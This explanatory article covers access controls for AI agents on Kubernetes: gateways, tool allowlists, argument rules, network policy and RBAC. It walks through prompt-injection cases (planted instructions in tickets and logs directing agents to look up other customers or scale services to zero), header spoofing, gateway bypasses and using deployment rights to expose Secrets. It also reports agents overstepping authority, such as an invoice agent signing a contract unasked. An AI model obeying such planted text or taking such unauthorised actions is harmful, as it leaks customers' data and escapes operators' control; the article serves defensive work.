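# Network, Admission and Role-Based Controls on AI Agents That Handle Sensitive Data: What They Stop and What They Miss

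## How an agent works inside a cluster, and who checks what

A language model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, has other software carry it out and reads the result, until it produces a final answer. Companies use agents to answer support tickets, review code and repair running services. Much of that work requires sensitive data, meaning credentials, personal data or confidential business data whose disclosure would do harm.

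Many companies run their agents on Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs across a group of machines (a cluster). They often use its built-in security controls to restrict what agents can do. Role-based access control (RBAC) sets which operations each role may perform on which kinds of object. Network policy sets which network connections a program may open or accept. Admission control checks each request to create, change or delete an object in the cluster, after authorisation and before the cluster stores the change.

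Engineers designed these controls for ordinary software, whose behaviour follows from code that a person can review. An agent's behaviour also depends on the text it reads. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a layered design for securing agents on Kubernetes, on the view that no existing Kubernetes mechanism deals with this problem alone. The paper supports its design by argument and contains no measurements. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts the Kubernetes project, made a similar point about language models in general in March 2026. Kubernetes can schedule and isolate a program, but it cannot judge whether a prompt should go through, whether a response contains sensitive data or whether a model should have a particular tool.

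### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes step by step how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The program first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at a step. The context holds the developer's standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's goal. The list gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and a specification of its arguments. The program then sends the context to the model endpoint, the network address at which the model runs, often on an outside provider's machines.

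The model then returns either a final message, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request to run one named operation with given arguments. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the operation, appends the output to the context and sends the longer context back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one turn.

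The append step matters most for confidentiality. In the basic loop, whatever a tool returns goes into the model's next request without review or filtering. If a log search returns four hundred lines and one contains a password, the password enters the context even if the task didn't need it.

A tool result also stays in the conversation history. Codex resends the whole history with every request, partly so that the provider need not store the conversation between requests, which some customers require. If an agent makes *n* tool calls and all the results are the same size, the first result is sent *n* times, and the total, counting repeats, is *n*(*n* + 1)/2 results. Caching saves the provider from recomputing the repeated part, but Codex still sends the text. OpenAI's interface also lets a program refer to an earlier response by an identifier instead of resending it, but then the provider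 has to store the history. When the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far, so information from an early result can remain after the result itself is removed.

Podala Narasimha identifies two more properties of the loop that affect security. The model picks the tool and its arguments at run time, so nobody can list the agent's actions in advance. Many agents also keep a memory between sessions, so text from one task can affect another.

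Agents commonly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that CNCF describes as giving client programs a uniform way to use the operations a tool server publishes. The tool server carries out each call, usually with its own credentials, and returns the result. A tool call can therefore have different permissions from the agent's own program. In Codex, for example, the sandbox covers only the built-in command-line tool, and Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

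### The parts of a cluster

A pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs, is one or more containers (packaged programs) that share a network address. An agent can run in a pod like any other program. But pods don't suit agents perfectly, because an agent tends to be a single long-lived process that sits idle for hours and sometimes executes code that a model has just written. The Kubernetes project is developing an object called Sandbox for this kind of workload.

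A namespace is a named division of the cluster, and administrators can write rules that apply only to one namespace. A service account is the identity a program in a pod uses to make requests to the cluster.

Those requests go to the API server, the component through which programs and people read and change the cluster's objects. The API server identifies the requester, then uses RBAC to check whether that identity may perform the operation. If the request would create, change or delete an object, the API server then runs the admission checks before storing the result. Requests to read an object skip the admission checks.

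The network plug-in connects pods to each other and to the outside world. Some plug-ins also enforce network policy. When a pod queries a database or calls a web service, the traffic does not pass through the API server, so RBAC and admission control do not check it.

### A support agent with five tools

The following company and its agent are invented. The company has 10,000 customers and runs a support agent in a namespace of its own. Each ticket concerns one customer. The agent has five tools:

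- Read a ticket. The customer wrote the text.
- Read a customer record from the company's database, with the customer's name, contact details, contract and payment status.
- Read application logs, which the tool server fetches through the API server. The logs mix lines about many customers, and now and then a developer's mistake leaves a credential in them.
- Update the outside customer-management service, which another company hosts and in which support staff keep notes on each case. The customer who opened the ticket can see part of the case.
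- Change a deployment, the Kubernetes object that specifies which container image a service runs, with what settings and in how many copies.

Each tool has a separate tool server. The tool servers run in their own pods in a neighbouring namespace, each with its own service account and any other credentials it needs. The model endpoint belongs to an outside provider.

Suppose a customer writes that invoice exports have failed since the morning. The agent reads the ticket, then the customer's record, then the export service's logs, which show that the service keeps running out of memory. It writes a note in the customer-management service, raises the memory limit in the export service's deployment, and finishes with a short message to the support team. This takes six requests to the model endpoint. Five of them contain the ticket, four contain the customer record and three contain the log lines.

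| Event | In this task | Control that acts |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation of a read | A tool server requests the customer's record, or the export service's logs | The database's own access rules for the record; Kubernetes RBAC for the logs |
| Data enters the context | The agent program appends the result and sends it to the model endpoint | Redaction (removing or replacing sensitive values), if the tool server does it before returning the result |
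| Tool-call check | The model requests an update to the customer-management service, with a note as the argument | Tool permissions, which set the tools and sometimes the arguments an agent may use; the agent program or a gateway (a proxy that checks and logs each call) applies them |
| Network connection | The tool server connects to the outside service | Network policy, through the network plug-in |
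| Admission check on a change | A tool server requests the higher memory limit from the API server | Admission control, once RBAC has authorised the request |

If a gateway is in place, it checks reads as well as updates, so a tool-call check precedes every event on the list. The agent's pod also connects to the model endpoint at every turn of the loop, and the agent cannot work unless network policy permits that connection. A single change can pass through several controls in a row. In Podala Narasimha's example, an agent proposes to restart a payment service. The gateway suspends the call, an engineer approves exactly that call, the tool server submits it, and the API server applies both RBAC and admission control before the restart happens.

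### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a model is useful because it follows instructions in ordinary language, but it cannot reliably tell which text came from someone with authority because instructions, documents and tool results all reach it as one sequence of tokens. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, in which a database runs user input as a command. He distinguishes prompt injection, whose victim is typically the user, from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from the model.

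The support agent reads text from strangers all day. A ticket might contain a complaint about exports, followed by a paragraph telling any assistant handling the case to look up a different customer and add that customer's details to the case notes. The security vendor Reco ran a similar test. It planted a fake routing note inside a sales record, and an agent on one of Anthropic's Fable models queried an unrelated company's deals while drafting a follow-up message, even though its standing instructions told it to treat the contents of records as data. This is one case from a company that sells protection, so it is good evidence that an agent can follow planted instructions, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

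The largest body of data on how often attempts to hijack agents succeed comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which analyses a public competition. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, in 41 scenarios. In 32 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer to the user gave no sign of it; in the other nine, the researchers checked only one of these two conditions. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

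These figures could overstate or understate the risk. Unlike a stranger filing a ticket, the attackers could see the conversation so far and knew the exact tool call they had to provoke, so the researchers treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the percentages are per attempt, and someone who can file tickets for free can keep trying, so a determined attacker's overall chance of success may be higher. The harmful actions were also chosen to resemble the agent's normal work, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read, which makes them hard to pick out in a log.

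Newer models resist prompt injection better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers given 15 tries on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. They never succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In September 2026 Anthropic described a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to date on an outside prompt injection benchmark. So the best models no longer fit Willison's June 2025 remark that a model reading a malicious web page would very probably obey it. But some attacks still succeed, and OpenAI has conceded that the problem may never go away completely.

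### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

A successful injection does not always do much damage. Willison observes that data theft requires three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate with the outside. He lists seventeen such attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to GitHub's MCP server in mid-2025. GitHub's server met all three conditions by itself. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and open pull requests that carried the private material out. Vendors mostly fixed their products by blocking outside communication. This is harder than it sounds because loading an image from a chosen address or showing the user a link to click can leak data.

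Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the three properties within a session. An agent that needs all three should run under supervision, which usually means that a person approves its actions. Meta's third property is wider than Willison's because it covers changing the state of a system as well as communicating externally. An injected instruction to delete a database is harmful even if no data is sent out.

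The support agent has all three properties under either definition. Customers write the tickets, the database and logs are private, and the notes in the outside service are a way for data to leave, especially because customers can read part of them. The deployment tool also counts as the third property under Meta's definition, but under Willison's it counts only if the agent can use it to start something that sends data. Removing any of the three properties would have a drawback for the company. The agent cannot do support work without reading tickets, and it can hardly answer a billing question without the customer's record. The obvious option is therefore to require approval for outgoing actions, which means someone has to read the notes.

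Podala Narasimha argues that Kubernetes suits this kind of rule well, because each property corresponds to something an administrator can configure. Tool permissions govern which content the agent reads, RBAC and the placement of credentials govern its access to private data, and network policy governs external communication. The correspondence is only rough, because the customer records sit in a database outside the reach of Kubernetes RBAC, and network policy has to allow traffic to the outside service.

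### A fully misled model, and a mistaken one

No model resists every injection, so the cautious way to judge a control is to assume that an attack has already succeeded and consider what the control still prevents. Podala Narasimha puts this as "we grant the attacker the agent", meaning that after a successful injection the attacker chooses every later tool call and every argument. The same assumption applies to the support agent from here on. Instructions in the prompt and the model's training may make successful injections rarer, but they don't count as barriers. Podala Narasimha still trusts the API server, the machines' operating systems, the gateway and the software that evaluates policies, so the assumption doesn't cover an attacker who breaks one of those.

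An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that tries to renew the company's expiring subscription to a document-signing service so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. An employee would probably have asked first, and conventional software would have stopped because no rule covered the case. Podala Narasimha describes an agent that repeatedly restarts a failing deployment when the fault lies in a downstream database, and regards such loops as the most likely harm in practice because they need no adversary.

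Errors can expose data too. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all of the computer's variables instead, and leaked live passwords.

Meta states that the Rule of Two does not protect against agent mistakes. If the support agent takes tickets only from trusted customers, which removes the untrusted content, it can still confuse two customers with the same surname, fetch the wrong record, and write one customer's address and payment status into a note that the other can read.

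## Permissions on individual tool calls

A misled agent has to make tool calls to do most kinds of harm, so a company can limit the damage by checking each call against the agent's tool permissions before the call runs. Kubernetes has no built-in control that does this.

### Why network policy and RBAC cannot separate two tools

A tool call over MCP is usually an ordinary web request to the tool server's address. The request body is a structured message containing the method (`tools/call`), the name of the tool and the arguments. A server with forty tools receives calls to all of them at the same address and port.

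Network policy works on addresses and ports, so it can only allow or block an agent's access to the whole tool server. RBAC checks requests to the API server, and an agent's calls to a tool server don't go through it. Kubernetes Agentic Networking's *Tool Authorization in Agentic Networking* considers using RBAC anyway, by writing the tool's name where a role normally lists a verb such as "get" or "delete". An administrator could write such a role, but it would have no effect unless another component intercepted each call, read the tool's name and checked with the cluster's authorisation system whether the call was allowed.

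The support company ran each of its five tools on a separate server, so network policy could block one without affecting the others. Other servers publish many tools. Avlasov and Hughberg (2026), in *Envoy*, describe an agent that sorts GitHub issues. The agent needs only a few tools that read issues and comments, but GitHub's MCP server may publish dozens. An administrator who opens the network path for those few opens it for all of them.

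Separate servers don't solve the whole problem either, because one tool can take actions with very different consequences. The support agent's deployment tool can raise a service's memory limit, but it can also stop the service by setting the number of copies to zero.

### One call through a gateway

Suppose the support agent asks to raise the export service's memory limit from 512 MB to 1 GB, and the company has put a gateway in front of its tool servers.

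The gateway first has to establish who is calling. Avlasov and Hughberg describe a set-up using the open-source proxy Envoy, in which the agent and the proxy show each other certificates when they connect, and the agent's certificate gives its identity. Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* (2026) describes a simpler product from the company Tuskira, in which the agent sends a key and the name of a profile with every request. The key ties the caller to a role, and the profile determines which tools the caller may use. If a key has no profile attached, the caller may by default name any profile. This default should be changed, because a thief with that key can pick the profile with the broadest access. Podala Narasimha also wants the gateway to identify the person the agent is working for. The gateway swaps that person's token for a narrower one naming both the person and the agent, and the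 tool server then allows only what both of them may do.

Next the gateway reads the body of the request. Ordinary proxies forward bodies without parsing them, which is fast, but a gateway for agents may have to hold the whole message in memory because the tool's name can come at the end.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires clients to copy the method and tool name into the request's headers, where any proxy can read them without parsing the body. The headers are fine for routing traffic but unsafe for permissions, because the client writes both copies. In *MCP goes stateless with headers. Do you need an MCP-native data plane?*, Posta (2026) demonstrates the problem using agentgateway, an open-source gateway. The request's header names a harmless tool called `echo`, while its body calls a tool that prints the server's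 environment variables, including secrets. A proxy that reads only headers would forward this request, but agentgateway compares the two copies and rejects it. The MCP project's text for the change requires every server that processes the body to make the same comparison, and it forbids servers and proxies from trusting header values in security decisions. A header-only proxy is therefore safe only if every tool server behind it makes that comparison.

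The gateway then compares the caller, the tool and the arguments with its rules, and allows, denies or holds the call.

If the gateway allows the call, it forwards the request to the tool server. Tuskira's gateway attaches the real credential at this point, so the agent never holds it. If the gateway denies the call, the request never reaches the tool server, and the form of the refusal affects what the agent does next. Many clients treat a bare web error as a broken connection and give up. agentgateway instead returns an "unknown tool" error that the model can read and work around. This wording keeps an attacker who is probing for tools from learning that this one exists.

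In Podala Narasimha's design, a held call waits for a person, and the gateway shows that person who made the request, the stated reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the change. The approval expires, and it covers a hash of the tool and its arguments, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the tool or any argument changes. An engineer's approval of 1 GB for the export service therefore does not cover 8 GB, or 1 GB for another service.

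Finally, the gateway logs the call and its decision, with an identifier that links the entry to the rest of the task. A burst of denials is one of the better warning signs, since it often means someone is trying to steer the agent. But a log can also become another store of confidential data. Tuskira's demonstration set-up keeps the text of model requests and responses, up to 1 MiB of each, until an administrator turns this storage off.

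Gateways can check the tools as well as the calls. A model reads each tool's description, so whoever runs a tool server can plant an instruction in it. Podala Narasimha's gateway records a hash of every description when the company approves the tool, and quarantines the server if the description later changes. It also limits the size of tool results and strips markup that attackers use to hide instructions. He expects these last two measures to reduce prompt injection but not stop it.

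### Hiding a tool, naming it, checking its arguments

Rules on tool calls come in three degrees of fineness.

| Rule | What the gateway does | Effect on the deployment tool | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the tool | Removes it from the list of tools the model receives | The model never learns of the tool from the list | A call that names the tool anyway |
| Allowlist | Refuses any call to a tool not on the list | The agent may use all of the tool or none of it | Scaling to zero, if the tool is on the list |
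| Argument rule | Compares the values in the call with set limits | The agent may scale the export service, but not to zero | A harmful change that stays within the limits |

Hiding tools that a user isn't allowed to use makes the agent behave better. Posta gives the example of a user who may use 2 tools out of 100. Without filtering, the model receives all 100 and keeps trying ones it can't use. But hiding is a weak barrier, because an injected instruction can supply a hidden tool's name. For this reason, Tuskira's gateway, like agentgateway, checks each call as well as filtering the list.

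An allowlist blocks an injected tool name, but it can't help when the agent needs the tool for legitimate work, as the support agent needs the deployment tool. The danger then lies in the arguments. Podala Narasimha gives an example policy for this case, written in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that makes allow-or-deny decisions for other software. For each call, the gateway sends Open Policy Agent the agent, user, tool, arguments and some facts about the session.

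The policy starts from refusal. Two conditions block a call outright: a request to scale to zero copies, and a namespace that is not on the agent's list. If neither applies, the policy can allow the call in one of these ways:

- Tools that only read (fetching objects, logs and metrics) run at once, within the agent's namespaces.
- Opening a pull request, meaning a proposed change that a person must merge, runs at once if the repository is on the agent's list.
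- Scaling or restarting a service, or closing a machine to new pods, needs a person's approval if the namespace's name marks it as production.

A request to run two copies of the checkout service therefore waits for an engineer's approval, and a request to run zero copies fails even if an engineer would have approved it.

Small errors in such a policy can make it block too much or too little. As written, the policy refuses scaling to two copies in a *development* namespace because no permission matches it, although the same paper's table of autonomy levels lets agents make such changes unattended. Podala Narasimha calls the policies illustrative, and this error blocks too much rather than too little. An error that blocks too little is just as easy to make. The policy compares the copy count with the number zero, so if a tool server also accepts the text "0", a caller could send that and avoid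 the outright ban. An engineer would still see the request under this policy, but not under one that let scaling run without approval.

Argument rules can protect confidential data too. The planted paragraph in the earlier ticket told the agent to look up a different customer. The company could require the customer number in every database call to match the customer who opened the ticket. The gateway would then refuse both the planted lookup and the mistaken lookup involving the two customers who share a surname. The gateway has to get the ticket's customer number from the ticketing system or a signed token, because a misled agent would supply whatever number the attacker wanted. The rules in agentgateway can refer to the tool name, the arguments and the contents of the caller's signed token, which is enough to write this rule.

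### XAccessPolicy, the Kubernetes version

Kubernetes developers are building tool permissions into the cluster's configuration. In October 2025, *Request for new kubernetes-sigs repo for Agentic Networking* (Lieberman, 2025) proposed a repository for developing rules on traffic between agents and tools. The resulting project, Kubernetes Agentic Networking, defines two kinds of cluster object. An XBackend describes a tool server, inside or outside the cluster. An XAccessPolicy sets which identities may use that server and what they may do with it.

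To give the support agent its deployment tool, an administrator would create an XBackend for the tool server and an XAccessPolicy that points to it. The policy would name the agent's service account, the method `tools/call` and the tool. By default, an agent can connect to a server and list its tools, but it cannot call any of them until a policy allows it. A proxy between the agent and the server applies the policy.

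Of the three degrees of rule, the project currently supports allowlists but not hiding, and the proposal lists the filtering of tool lists as something still to explore. For argument rules, an administrator has to go beyond the simple list and either write a condition in Common Expression Language (CEL, a small language for true-or-false tests) or hand the decision to an outside service. The prototype supports both options, according to Kubernetes Agentic Networking's *Dynamic Auth*. It does not yet accept tokens from an outside identity provider as the source of a request, so a policy cannot use such a token to identify the person behind the agent.

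CEL conditions also don't carry over safely from one proxy to another, because the project has not standardised the names they use. For example, `request.path` includes the query string (the part of a web address after the question mark) in Envoy but not in agentgateway. A condition can therefore change meaning without warning when an administrator copies it from one to the other.

The prototype's policy list cannot allow one resource address and refuse another. In MCP, resources are documents or records that a server offers for reading, and a client requests one by its address, in a field called `uri`. The prototype instead compares the list with a field called `name`, whatever the method. The project acknowledges this gap but has put off the fix. Until it is fixed, a company that wants to control reads of customer records is better off publishing the lookup as a tool, whose name the policy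 can match.

All of this is still a prototype. The project's documentation labels the interface provisional and warns against implementing it or using it in production. In Kubernetes Agentic Networking's process, "provisional" means that contributors agree on the goals but not on the details of the implementation. A proposal must then pass through the implementable and experimental stages before it becomes standard and reasonably stable. Companies that need tool permissions today therefore use a separate gateway.

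### Rules in the prompt and rules outside the model

Writing the rule into the agent's instructions would be much cheaper than running a gateway. Two experiments from 2026 compare the approaches.

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, built a collection of 507 tools modelled on real services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, sorted them into subject areas, and wrote 200 tasks that push an agent towards a tool outside its area. Some requests name the forbidden operation and some only imply it. In other tasks, the user claims special authority or a harmless first step leads to a forbidden one. Each model saw between 71 and 182 tools. It received no guidance, a list of its permitted tools with a ban on all others, or only the permitted tools, after a proxy had removed the rest. The table gives the share of the 200 tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

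| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Proxy removes other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The claims of authority worked best against Haiku, which chose the forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks when given no guidance. In one, a user who claimed to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000, and the model picked the refund tool. The allowlist in the prompt cut Haiku's failure rate on such tasks to 22%. On tasks that only implied the forbidden action, Qwen failed slightly more often with the allowlist (58%) than without it (52%).

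The zeros in the last column follow from the experiment's design, because a model that has to choose from a list of permitted tools can't choose a forbidden one. The proxy also checks each call when it arrives, but the experiment included no attacks on that check, so it does not test whether the proxy withstands attack.

The middle column probably overstates the danger for a model like Haiku, because Uppala forced the models to pick a tool every time. In a second test, he let them decline and gave them 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy. With the allowlist in the prompt, Haiku made no tool call in 99% of cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. The tasks were different, so these figures don't replace those in the table, but they suggest that a careful model obeys a written allowlist far more often when it is allowed to decline. They also confirm that this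 does not hold for weaker models. All three models are small and none is recent, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

Filtering had a mixed effect on legitimate requests. Of 140 such requests, Llama succeeded on 82.1% with the proxy and 77.9% with the prompt, while Qwen succeeded on 48.6% with the proxy and 60.7% with the prompt. The proxy took a median of about 1.5 milliseconds per request on a single machine.

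*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shaoib and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder case in which an agent sometimes needs a dangerous tool. In each of 130 scenarios, a model managing a computer network receives a task from an operator and a piece of text, such as a ticket, log or chat message, then proposes one tool call. Eighty scenarios contain a planted instruction, half of them crude and half plausible, such as a fake approval from a manager. Forty are harmless. In the remaining ten, the approval is genuine and the model should change the configuration.

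The test ran three small open models on the 80 attacks, for 240 runs in all. When the system carried out whatever the model proposed, 82.5% of the actions were unsafe. Safety instructions in the prompt reduced this to 25.6%, and marking the untrusted text as untrusted reduced it to 18.3%. A second query, which asked a model to judge the proposed call without showing it the untrusted text, reduced it to 10%.

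A fixed rule that always blocked the configuration tool also blocked every approved change. It still left a 5% rate of unsafe actions, probably because the agents could do harm with other tools, such as those that reveal sensitive network details. A gate written in ordinary code performed best. It looked up the official change record and checked that the tool, device, exact change and time window all matched. It let through no unsafe actions in 240 runs and allowed every approved change.

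The gate stopped the attacks, but it is more informative that it also allowed the approved changes, since a rule that blocked everything would stop the attacks too. As with Uppala's proxy, the absence of successful attacks follows largely from the design, because the check never reads the ticket and so a fake approval written there cannot pass it. The evidence that the gate allows approved changes is thin, at ten scenarios. Shayoni and colleagues also assume that attackers cannot alter the change records, and they test only a single step, so the experiment did not cover an agent that reads a poisoned log and acts three calls later.

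The support company should have its deployment tool check something the agent can't write before accepting a change. A rule that accepts a change because the ticket mentions an approval is no better than a rule in the prompt.

### An agent with one way out

Argument rules do little if the agent can bypass the gateway. Podala Narasimha's reference architecture therefore lets the agent's pod connect only to the cluster's name service, the gateway and the model endpoint, so the pod cannot reach the API server directly. The tool servers run in a separate namespace, hold the credentials and make the requests that change the cluster.

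The architecture sorts tools into those that observe, those that propose and those that act. Tools that observe run automatically everywhere, and so do tools that propose, since a person reviews the result. Tools that act run automatically in development but need approval in production, where agents may not delete anything. He recommends a proposing version of every acting tool. The support agent would then open a pull request with the new memory limit and an engineer would merge it, leaving the company with a record of the change and an easy way to undo it.

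He traces an attack through the design. An attacker who controls one program in the cluster writes an instruction into a log line, directing any agent that reads it to free capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero. A separate reading agent, which cannot change anything, passes the log to the planning agent as quoted data. If the planning agent proposes the change anyway, the gateway refuses it. If someone has misconfigured the gateway, admission control refuses it at the API server. He counts these as three independent barriers.

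These controls are only partly independent. The quoting works only if the model treats quoted text as data, which a cautious design can't count on. The gateway and admission control don't depend on the model, but both rules check for a copy count of zero, so having both mainly protects against a mistake in setting up either one. If the support company copied both rules for its deployment tool, neither would catch a memory limit too small for the export service to start.

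Podala Narasimha has not measured attack success, added delay or cost, but he lists the experiments that would. They include running injection attacks built for Kubernetes with each layer switched on and off, and counting the approvals each level of autonomy requires. Until someone runs them, the case for the architecture rests on its logic, which is sound for calls that pass through the gateway and break a rule.

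### Calls that no rule catches

An agent that can run commands in its own pod may be able to bypass the gateway and contact a tool server directly, unless network rules make the tool servers accept connections only from the gateway. Podala Narasimha keeps admission control as a second check because it still applies if an attacker bypasses the gateway and calls the API server with a stolen token. Uppala also notes that his proxy offers no protection when one agent hands work to another with wider permissions. If the support agent can pass a request to an operations agent, the gateway will check the operations agent's rights.

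A harder problem is that the rules described so far check each call separately. The support agent may read a customer's record and write a note in the customer-management service. Both calls can satisfy every rule and together publish the customer's payment status. The rules also allow a call that scales the export service down by one copy, even if it is the tenth such call in a row.

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose rules can span several calls. It adds about ten lines of code to an agent program, and before each tool call that code sends the details to a central server. The server decides by fixed rules, by asking a language model or by asking a person. A rule can refer to the agent's identity, the arguments, the destination and the history of the session. The support company could write a rule that sends every note to a person for approval once the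 session has read a customer's record, or that refuses all notes once the session has read the records of two different customers.

This addresses the problem of combined calls, but it has weaknesses. Luo and colleagues compare their system with ten others by listing features, and report no test of how many attacks it stops. The history shows that the agent read a record, but not whether the note contains anything from it, so the company must either hold harmless notes or let harmful ones go. The system can also ask a language model, but that kind of check failed in a tenth of the runs in NetInjectBench. The code that enforces the decision is inside the agent program, which Podala Narasimha does not trust. If the agent also runs code written by the model, that code might reach a tool without asking the server. Running the same history rules in a gateway would remove this weakness, but the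 gateway would have to keep the history itself, because the July 2026 revision of MCP dropped the sessions that linked a client's calls.

Limits on repetition are a simpler form of history rule, and they suit cases where an agent makes mistakes without any attacker involved. Podala Narasimha caps the number of changes to any one object, and after several failed repairs stops the agent and passes the problem to a person. The cap would soon end a loop of useless restarts.

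None of these rules can test whether a permitted action is wise. Raising the export service's memory limit may fix the fault, or it may hide a memory leak in the program for another week. The agent that bought a document-signing subscription used an approved vendor and stayed within its spending limit, but the purchase may still have been unwise. Podala Narasimha leaves such judgements to human approval and lists delay and approval fatigue as drawbacks.

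If the support agent handles 200 tickets a day and writes one note for each, approving every note at a minute apiece takes more than three hours a day, and a person who has approved 150 good notes may not read the next one closely. The agent also writes the reason shown on the approval screen for each call. If an attacker controls the agent, the attacker wrote that reason, and the engineer has only the arguments and the preview to go on.

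## Role-based access control and the data an agent can read

Once a gateway lets a tool call through, the rights attached to the tool server's own credentials determine what data the call can return. Kubernetes RBAC sets those rights for the support agent's log and deployment tools, but the customer database and the outside customer-management service each have their own permission system.

### How the API server decides a request

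When the support agent asks for the export service's logs, the log tool server sends the API server a request to read the log of one pod in the namespace `exports`, along with its own service account token. From the token, the API server works out a user name, `system:serviceaccount:tools:log-reader`, and the account's groups. It then reduces the request to a few attributes: the user and groups, the verb (`get`), the resource (`pods`), the subresource (`log`), the namespace and the pod's name. According to Kubernetes' *Authorization*, the decision depends only on attributes of this kind, so the log's contents do not affect it.

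Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes the four kinds of object that hold RBAC rules. A Role lists rights within one namespace, and a ClusterRole lists rights that can extend to the whole cluster. Neither has any effect until a binding attaches it to a user, a group or a service account. A RoleBinding grants the rights in one namespace, and a ClusterRoleBinding grants them across the cluster. For the log request, the API server looks for a binding that applies in `exports`, covers `log-reader` and points to a role with a rule for `get` on `pods/log`, and it authorises the request if it finds one. If nothing matches and no other authorisation system in the cluster approves the request, the API server refuses it with a 403 error.

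The log tool does not use the agent's own service account, so giving the agent's pod a narrow role would not limit what the tool returns. Service accounts outside the cluster's system namespace start with almost no rights, and the company can leave the agent's account that way. Podala Narasimha also advises against placing a token in any pod that does not call the API server.

### Rules that only add, and objects that come whole

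Kubernetes RBAC has no deny rules. An account has all the rights of every role it holds, directly or through a group. An administrator therefore cannot grant access to everything in a namespace and then exclude Secrets, the objects that store passwords and keys. The role has to list each permitted kind of object, because a wildcard would cover Secrets and any kinds of object added to the cluster later.

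Groups make broad grants easy to miss. Every service account belongs to a group for its namespace and another for the whole cluster, so if someone once gave a role to "all service accounts" to get a program working, the log tool server has that role too. Removing the server's own binding would not take it away. An administrator can check for this with `kubectl auth can-i list secrets --namespace exports --as system:serviceaccount:tools:log-reader`, which prints yes or no whether the right comes from the account's own binding or a group's.

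A role cannot select fields within an object either. To read the export service's logs, the log tool server must first find the service's pods, which requires the verb `list` on pods. This returns each pod's full definition, including its environment variables. If a developer put a database password directly in one of those variables, the tool server receives it too. Kubernetes leaves rules about particular fields to admission control, which does not run on reads. An administrator can add an outside authorisation service alongside RBAC, but it also decides from request attributes and cannot hide a field. The tool server can remove the environment variables before passing the result to the agent, but the protection then depends on the tool server's code.

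Access to logs is just as hard to divide. A rule can name individual pods, but a deployment gives its pods new names whenever it replaces them, so in practice the narrowest rule covers a whole namespace. Anyone who can read the export service's log can see its lines about every customer.

In Kubernetes, `get` reads one object, `list` reads a collection and `watch` follows changes, but all three can return the full contents of the objects. An administrator might grant `list` on Secrets so that an agent can check whether a key exists, expecting to reveal only names. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that the response includes the contents of every Secret. The built-in read-only role, `view`, excludes Secrets because they can hold service account credentials, and anyone who reads such a credential can act as that account.

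### Rights to change that are also rights to read

Anyone who can create or edit a workload in a namespace can attach any Secret in that namespace to it and run it under any service account there. A misled support agent could use the deployment tool to attach a Secret to the export service and add a start-up command that prints it, then collect the Secret with the log tool. Neither tool server needs permission to read Secrets. A review of what the agent can read might skip the deployment tool because it is used to make changes.

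Whether this works depends first on what the deployment tool accepts. The agent can do it with a tool that takes a complete deployment definition, unless an admission policy refuses the change, but not with one that takes only a service name and a memory limit.

Several other rights have the same effect. Permission to create tokens for service accounts lets the holder act as those accounts. `get` on `nodes/proxy`, a harmless-sounding permission that the builder of a monitoring tool might well request, lets the holder run commands in every pod on a machine, bypassing both the audit log and admission control. Podala Narasimha would give agents only roles confined to a namespace, and those roles would not allow them to run commands in pods, create tokens, or access Secrets or RBAC objects.

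Kubernetes advises administrators to treat boundaries inside a namespace as weak and to put things that need different levels of trust in different namespaces. The support company should therefore keep the payment service's Secrets out of `exports`, because the deployment tool can expose anything in that namespace.

### Customer records and outside services

Kubernetes RBAC does not govern customer records, which are rows in a database. When the lookup tool server connects to the database, the database checks the server's database account against roles the company defined in it.

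Database roles can restrict access more finely than cluster roles. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, can limit a role to certain columns of a table and filter rows by a policy. The company could let the agent read contact details and payment status but not contract terms. However, someone has to set this up, and applications often connect through one account that can read whole tables. The company has less control over access to the customer-management service. The service's provider decides which roles exist, and the tool server's key has whatever rights the company gave it when creating it.

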